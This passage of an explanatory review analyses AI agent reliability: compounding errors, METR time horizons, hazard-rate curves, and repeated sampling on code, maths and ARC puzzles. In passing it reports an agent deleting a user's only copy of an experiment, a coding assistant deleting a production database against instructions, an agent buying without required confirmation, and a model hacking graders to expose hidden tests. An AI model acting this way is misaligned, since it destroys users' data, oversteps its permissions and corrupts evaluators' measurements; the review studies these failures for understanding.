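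| Pattern of errors | Chance of an error after an error | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Depends on the previous step | 40.4% | 4.7% |
| A few very poor runs | 40.8% | 41% |

The invented case also has mixed difficulty, and its errors follow one another almost exactly as often as in the real data, even though no error makes another more likely within a run. The 40.4% therefore doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next.

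A study cited by Wang and colleagues is more informative because it compares repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Some departures may have been acceptable alternatives. Experiments that put false answers into the history, like those on self-conditioning, give more direct evidence that earlier errors can cause later ones.

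Persistent errors can still make an agent less successful when agents are compared at the same rate of new errors rather than the same average accuracy. In the three-state model, an agent that stays confused for longer has a lower recovery rate, so more of its errors become fatal. Khanal and colleagues are therefore right that lasting confusion is dangerous, but their formula for error-free runs does not describe this danger, which comes from failing to recover.

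### Harder tasks can look like decay

Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks into four groups by how long they estimated a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each task three times. With the standard setup, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

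The paper's test of whether success fell faster than independent errors would predict assumes that a medium task has twice as many steps as a short one and a long task four times as many. If errors are independent, a model's success rate on medium tasks should then be the square of its rate on short tasks, and its rate on long tasks should be the fourth power. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better on long tasks, so the results as a whole don't show the accelerating decline that the paper describes.

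The assumption about steps is also doubtful. The researchers note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software work of the same duration needs 15 to 25. Across all ten models, the average share of each document task completed fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, while in software it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. A short software task might involve correcting a single line, while a very long one might involve moving a whole program to a newer version of its programming language, which takes more steps, many of them harder.

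Some agents failed before many errors could accumulate. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as evidence of correlated errors. If each step were equally hard and errors built up only gradually, an agent should start a long task about as well as a short one. The higher rate of early failure suggests that the first part of a long task was harder or larger.

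The experiment's limits could also lower success on long tasks. Software stopped a run if it used too many steps or more than 120,000 input tokens, or if the agent kept repeating the same tool call. An agent working correctly but slowly could reach the step or token limit, especially on a long task. To separate these causes, researchers would need tasks that differ in length but are equally hard at each step, with limits high enough for the longest task.

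### Tests, checkpoints and undo

In the three-state model, a test helps an agent recover by revealing that the run is contaminated, but only if the error affects something the test checks. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A second model that reviews the run may catch errors that tests miss, but it may not find where they began. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in failed runs. None picked the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs.

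A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state that an agent can return to once it knows something is wrong. Wang and colleagues read their 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent to just before its error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake. They didn't test these judgements by repeating the runs with checkpoints. A written record of past observations doesn't guarantee recovery either. When Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the run, none of the ten models did better on the longer tasks and six did worse.

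Restoring the agent doesn't reverse what it has done elsewhere. A restored agent may send a payment again because it no longer has a record of the first one. An agent can also repeat an action without being restored, if the confirmation gets lost. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues describe, agents that simply tried again after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request had a unique label that let the receiving service recognize a repeat. Such a label can prevent a second payment, but it can't recover money sent to the wrong person.

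Some irreversible errors don't show up in the success rate. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory holding the only copy of a long experiment. It then completed its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. Their review found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar incidents outside benchmarks, such as a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The paper scores the severity of harm separately from task success and excludes that score from its overall reliability average, because good results on most runs could hide a rare disaster.

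The three-state model has no direct path from clean to failed, so it leaves out errors of this kind. If each step also had a 0.1% chance of an irreversible, fatal error, an agent that repaired every other mistake would still have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Preventing such errors requires stopping the agent before it acts, for example by having a person approve deletions and payments. That safeguard can fail too. Rabanser and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

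## Reading METR's time horizons as failure rates

Studies of single runs show how an agent fails, but not how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. To measure that, researchers have mostly used data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that has tested dozens of models on software tasks that take humans from under a minute to about 30 hours. METR's main figure, the 50% time horizon, resembles the horizon length in the p^n formula but is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failing is the same in each of those minutes, as the formula implies.

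### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR first pays skilled people to do each task and times them. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

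Each agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original data, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and a program scores the results. The agent's speed doesn't affect its horizon. Agents usually work faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time. Written in terms of the time t itself, the curve is

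success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2^β. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, and the suite need not contain any task of exactly that length.

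### The latest values and their limits

The curve for GPT-4, released in 2023, crosses 50% at about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a crossing at about 110 minutes for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. METR posts updated results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last usable estimates there, from the first half of 2026, are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough.

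Even estimates inside that range are rough. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models. The lower bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes, and the note's author could not say whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. They were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

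### When a success is a cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the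 rate.

The three results differ so much partly because METR's curve is shallow. If its slope, β, is 0.7, a model that succeeds on half of all 11.3-hour tasks has, by definition, a horizon of 11.3 hours. If its success rate at that length rose to 90% and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be about 260 hours. No task in the suite is nearly that long, so the higher figure is entirely an extrapolation. Leaving out the cheating attempts caused a different problem because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

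METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also thought, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far more capable than its rivals. A failure rate depends on which actions are counted as acceptable, and here that choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheats as failures measures whether the model will do the task as asked, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating, because an attempt that ended in a cheat might have succeeded honestly.

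### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's original data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. Its success rate then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

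success(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks, about 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. This is p^n, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, each of which the agent has to get right. That would explain why an agent that can complete a one-day task may still fail a two-day task.

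The half-life also determines the horizon for any other success rate q, which is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour half-life therefore has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. METR measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

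Ord compared the curves by eye and found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test. He also inferred that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but a constant failure rate doesn't imply this. In the three-state model of agents' runs, an agent that repairs five errors out of six also settles into an almost constant failure rate, set by the errors it doesn't repair.

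A constant failure rate fitted people's results badly. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant rate would leave 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves only 0.4%, so the mismatch is much larger than he stated. He suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability, which would make the average fall more slowly than any one person's success rate. He added in a footnote that tasks of differing difficulty could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

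### Hamilton's curves and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a January blog post with a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task. This is the Weibull curve, common in studies of machine failure and human survival:

success(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape κ sets whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next.

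Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a much better λ, but κ showed no relation to model size. After METR released new data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had a λ similar to that of people but still had a higher κ. Hamilton took this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through its first minutes rarely fail later, while models have a higher risk of random failure throughout. He warned that the data are limited and that the estimates of κ and λ depend on each other. The human figure also combines people of different ability, which lowers κ even if each person has a constant hazard.

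In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the results put κ clearly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The table shows what the competing curves imply for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 99% horizon |
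|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 66% | 41% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.8 | 75% | 36% | 25% | 16% | 12 seconds |

A lower κ raises the success rate on long tasks and reduces it on short ones. It also makes the 99% horizon too short to be meaningful, since no real task takes a person 0.04 seconds.

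Between 15 minutes and two hours, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and the logistic curve are nearly the same, and METR's data isn't enough to distinguish them. In Hamilton's test, each curve did better for seven of the fourteen models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. But the curves differ greatly at high success rates. Ord reports that, on METR's data, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the length that the logistic curve predicts. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Better curve fitting won't help much, because there are too few tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated to one another.

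### Why a falling curve can mislead

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argued in November that none of these fits can show what happens to the hazard as an agent works through a task. Each METR task has one length, so the curve compares different tasks, which vary in difficulty as well as length. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the overall hazard fell although no task became safer, and METR's curve could have the same cause.

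A κ below 1 could even come from hazards that rise. Suppose that for each kind of work, an agent never fails before a certain breaking point and always fails when it gets there, perhaps because the program has become too large for it to follow. For some kinds of work this point comes after ten minutes, for others after an hour or a day. Within each kind, the hazard jumps from zero to certain failure. But across all kinds of work, the success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, because more kinds pass their breaking point. If the breaking points are spread widely enough, a Weibull fit to the pooled results will give a κ below 1.

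Zhao proves a general version of this. In his model, every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape, w, and tasks differ only in a factor for difficulty. The pooled curve has its own shape, κ, and any w of at least κ can produce exactly the same pooled curve. So a fit of κ = 0.6 shows only that w is at least 0.6, and the hazard within a task could fall, stay level or rise. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

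The objection removes the evidence for Ord's second position but does not re-establish his first. He changed his mind because the values of κ were uniformly low, but variation in task difficulty would produce such values. He had already described this problem in a 2025 footnote.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task a second time helps show whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks, which the pooled curve can't show. Failures are concentrated when runs of the same task agree more often than they would if all tasks were equally hard. The same reasoning applies to the 20 attempts at each simulated business task.

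Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of cases, all of METR's runs of one model on one task had the same outcome. A version of METR's curve that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, rather than about luck on a given run.

To infer the hazard from agreement between runs, Zhao writes the chance of success on a task as exp(−Z(t/λ)^w), where Z is the task's difficulty and t is its length. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z(t/λ)^w). A single run has the same chance on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/w) times as long, because the extra length also doubles the exponent. With a constant hazard (w = 1), this factor is 2, so completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. The factor is 1.4 if the hazard rises (w = 2) and 3.2 if it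 falls (w = 0.6).

Researchers can measure this factor by comparing, at each task length, how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed. The table uses METR's curve with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | w | One run of a one-hour task succeeds | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |
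| Sudden breaking point | unlimited | 50% | 50% |

A gently falling hazard and a constant one differ by only three percentage points here, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases, covering 33 models in Time Horizon 1.0 and 20 in the newer Time Horizon 1.1. The two are not independent tests, because 155 of the 170 tasks in the older release also appear among the 228 in the newer one.

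No model's 95% interval fell entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. Zhao treats this as a failure to find a decline, not as proof that there is none. The older data point to a rising hazard for the five models with the longest horizons (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). Their estimates of w ranged from 2.3 to 4.1, and the lowest bound of any of their intervals was about 1.3.

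The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading models had intervals that indicated a rising hazard. When he kept only pairs of runs started at different times, five of the ten had enough data, and three of those still had such intervals. None of the ten did when he kept only tasks that people had completed against the clock, and neither did any of the six he could test on tasks with only estimated times. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates for the typical model also moved closer to a constant hazard in both sets. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining the two kinds of task. Noise in the human times could also contribute, though ordinary random timing errors would hide a rise rather than create one.

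All these results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a software fault, they will agree too often and make the hazard seem to rise. Comparing runs started at different times removes that problem, but not faults that persist between them.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks and long ones.
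- The choice of which tasks to run more than once, or to exclude because of errors, doesn't distort the comparison between lengths.
- METR's logistic curve has the right shape.
- An hour-long task carries the same risk as the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is needed only to interpret w as a hazard within a task. It is the hardest to accept, because METR's eight-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones, not longer runs of them. Without the assumption, a w above 1 means only that failure becomes likely faster than human time grows. That could happen because errors lead to more errors, or because the parts of long tasks are harder for an agent. Khanal and colleagues' experiment on agents' long tasks had the same problem.

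To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths. Experiments such as Hou and colleagues' come close, because they lengthen a task without changing the operation at each step. Hou and colleagues found that the hazard rises with length, but they studied letter shifting and long addition, where no test reveals a mistake along the way. There is good evidence that hazards rise on mechanical tasks without feedback, but no evidence yet settles the question for software work.

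### How well human time measures difficulty

All of these curves use human time to measure how much can go wrong in a task. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using AI models' results to estimate how hard each task in METR's suite was for them, then plotting that difficulty against human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Curves that allow for the flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, with most of the improvement coming from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

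A flat stretch is a problem for any reading of horizons as failure rates because, taken literally, it would mean that agents run almost no risk of failing between the second minute and the thirtieth. It more probably reflects which tasks METR happened to collect. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect longer tasks, if METR could build them, to continue the pattern of the existing ones.

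Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty, and Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this greatly affects the 80% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on three quarters of the tasks of some length and 20% of the time on the rest. It succeeds more than 80% of the time on a typical task, but only 76% of the time on a randomly chosen one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and he concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

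People working with METR disputed this in replies to the post. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so its figure should be close to the figure for random tasks. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say that METR measured typical tasks, but doubted that its curve measured random ones either. A statistician who does some work for METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long.

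The statistician guessed that the difference came from the tasks without human timings. An estimated time may be badly wrong, and Moss's model treats the error as if the task were unusually hard or easy for its length. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, and that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time. The lengths are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most, and the same uncertainty underlies Zhao's mixed results.

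### The horizon for succeeding every time

Repeated runs also measure dependable success more directly than a 99% horizon read off the end of a curve. In work that Zhao reports, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026) used the same METR data to fit curves to pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed. Averaged over the models, the task length at which this chance is 50% was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. If that ratio held for a model with a 12-hour horizon, the model would have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs on tasks of about 5 hours.

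The loss is smaller than a constant hazard would cause. With a constant hazard, succeeding on all four runs of a task would be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the 12-hour model would manage only 3 hours. In Zhao's model, ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a w of about 1.6. A rising hazard isn't necessary to explain these ratios, since any concentration of failures on particular tasks makes repeated success more likely.

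A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails often. With β = 0.7, METR's curve gives it an average success rate of about 65% on 5-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard for the model, it would succeed in all four runs of a task only 18% of the time, so a four-run rate of 50% again means that it almost always succeeds on many tasks and does badly on others. A user who repeats one kind of task can find out which group it belongs to and rely on the agent accordingly, but a user with a new 5-hour task each day can't, and should expect a success rate of about 65%.

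The horizon shrinks further as more consecutive successes are required. If the same relation held for a hundred runs in a row, the horizon would be about 18 times shorter than for one run, or 40 minutes for the 12-hour model. Researchers at Princeton who track agents on other tests also find a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy on those tests rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

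## Thousands of attempts at one problem: code, mathematics and ARC puzzles

In many experiments, a model gets credit for a problem if it succeeds just once, which is easier than succeeding every time. With thousands of attempts at each problem, even a weak model can reach a high score. How much ability the score shows depends on how easily a guess could have succeeded and on who or what picked out the successful attempt.

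### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used problems from GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), MiniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming problems). For each problem, they drew 10,000 independent samples from each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They reported coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solved, which is pass@k averaged over the set.

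They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from software projects. Each attempt was a complete agent run, so they stopped at 250 per bug. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. This comparison favours repeated attempts, because the tests used to score the results also picked out the successful run. A programmer without those tests would need another way to choose among the 250 versions.

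Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But the gains soon slowed. If every fault had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. It took 250 attempts per fault to reach 56%, because the model fixed some faults easily and others hardly ever.

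Weaker models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. It solved 10 of the 140 problems, and roughly 280 of its 1.4 million programs were correct. The eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. On MATH, however, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

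Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence some probability will reach 100% coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts that is feasible in practice.

### Why success across a set follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose smoothly with the number of attempts k, and fitted it with

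coverage(k) ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved is close to −a · k^b. This is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor. The formula fitted most of their results well, though not those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F.

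The power law is surprising because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

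Suppose the chance of success per attempt is below 10% for half the problems in a set, below 1% for a quarter, below 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. The table compares this set with a single problem that has a 1% chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts | One problem still unsolved | Share of the set still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 11% |
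| 10,000 | about 10^−44 | 5.6% |

After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mainly those whose chance of success, p, is below about 1/k. In this set, a tenfold increase in k halves their number. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C · p^(b−1), with b now positive, the unsolved share approaches C · Γ(b) · k^(−b) as k grows. Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant for any given b. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law at large k implies that the density of very hard problems has this form.

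The explanation matched the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed its own exponential curve, and the success rates had the predicted tail near zero. Jailbreaking experiments, in which researchers vary a harmful request until a model complies, produced an exception. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the sampling limit, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and success rose faster than a power law.

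The smooth curve therefore describes how difficulty varies within a set of problems. It doesn't mean that the model learns from its failures, because the attempts are independent. If a problem is still unsolved after 10,000 attempts, the curve doesn't show whether its success rate is one in a million or zero, so extending the curve to a million attempts requires an assumption about that rate.

### How much could guessing achieve?

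A high pass@k means little if random guessing would also achieve it. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program guesses uniformly at random. With 1,024 guesses, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. With 10,000 guesses, the chance is over 99.99%.

Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH therefore proves very little by itself. Its single-attempt success rate of 0.27% is less than three times the uniform guesser's. If 57% of the answers were whole numbers below 1,000, blind guessing with 10,000 attempts would match its score. Some MATH answers are fractions or formulas, which are harder to guess, but a guesser could do better by trying small numbers more often. A good baseline would score each problem using the 10,000 answers the same model gave to a different problem. That would keep the model's biases, such as one toward small numbers,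 but remove any benefit from being given the right question.

The Pythia models solved many MATH problems but no CodeContests problems. This may be partly because a working program is much harder to guess than a number, and partly because their training lacked code.

Brown and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning, but only for a model much stronger than Pythia-160M, on easier problems. They read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with final answers that matched the answer key. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, or 91%. Even on problems where the model was right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the four invalid ones were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. So a rare success by this model was usually a real solution, but the check doesn't show whether the same is true of Pythia-160M.

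Repeated sampling can reward an error, as the problem with the wrong answer key shows. The problem is to find a man's average loss over three horse races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key lists $3 because its working uses a second-race win of $10 instead of $11 to calculate the third-race loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct. The stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the GSM8K sample that lowered its coverage.

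### What weak verifiers do to repeated sampling

Measuring coverage on MATH requires an answer key. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing among the samples without one, by majority vote and with a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. Majority voting fails when the right answer appears only once in a thousand samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

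Programs come with tests, but tests sometimes accept wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) showed that these false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Extra attempts don't raise the share of accepted programs that are correct, so a system that samples until a program passes can't be right more often than that.

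To measure the effect, they used the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, to select programs, and longer, hidden tests to judge them. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. One such program should have returned only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained no decimals. For many of the weaker models, the limit was below what GPT-4o achieved with a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could have closed the gap.

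More attempts can make results worse if accepted errors do harm. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an 80% chance of a right program per attempt and a 1% chance of an accepted error, and half are hard, with chances of 0.1% and 2%. If a right program earns one point and an accepted error loses four, the second attempt raises the expected score but the third lowers it. By then, the system has finished nearly all the easy problems, and further attempts at the hard ones mostly add accepted errors. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. With the same penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, although it could be much higher for some models when the penalty was smaller.

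Tests also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems they could check. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 faults had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail it on another, so an attempt could pass by luck. Removing those faults hardly changed the trend. The MiniF2F results avoid most of these difficulties because Lean checks every step of a proof, so false positives should be extremely rare.

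### Greenblatt's programs for ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver can partly check an answer by testing the proposed rule on the pairs, without seeing the correct answer for the new grid.

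In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the method in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long and contained the grids as images and text, along with handwritten examples of how to reason about the puzzles. The system picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o how their outputs differed from the correct grids, and collected about 3,000 revised programs. It then chose three answers for the new grid by a vote among the programs that reproduced the example pairs.

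This solved 50% of a random sample of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. ARC Prize, the contest organisation Chollet co-founded, found that GPT-4o without this kind of sampling solved 9% of the public puzzles and 5% of a non-public set, as reported in its post *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The same post gives Greenblatt's score as 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

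Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score. At that rate, a system that scored 50% with 8,000 programs would need about 12 more doublings, or some 26 million programs per puzzle, to reach the 85% required for ARC Prize's main award by sampling alone. Nobody has tested whether the trend would continue that far.

### Luck, search or reasoning

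Lucky guessing is the least convincing explanation for these results. The system chose programs by how well they reproduced the example pairs, but the score depended on a new grid whose answer it had not seen. A program that fitted the examples by coincidence would usually fail on that grid. On about half the puzzles, at least one of the three submitted answers was right, so many of the selected programs must have captured the rule. Chance affected which of the 8,000 programs were right, but a second run should produce a similar overall score.

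The stronger objection is that the system searched instead of reasoning. Mitchell wrote that it was unclear whether the method did any abstraction, and that using so much computing power and handmade prompting violated the spirit of the challenge. She compared it to chess, where computers examine huge numbers of positions, while good human players examine few because they understand the kind of position they are looking at. In her view, a system that is better at abstraction needs less search. *MADIL* (2025), which presents a different approach to ARC, also describes generating masses of programs with a language model as a form of brute force.

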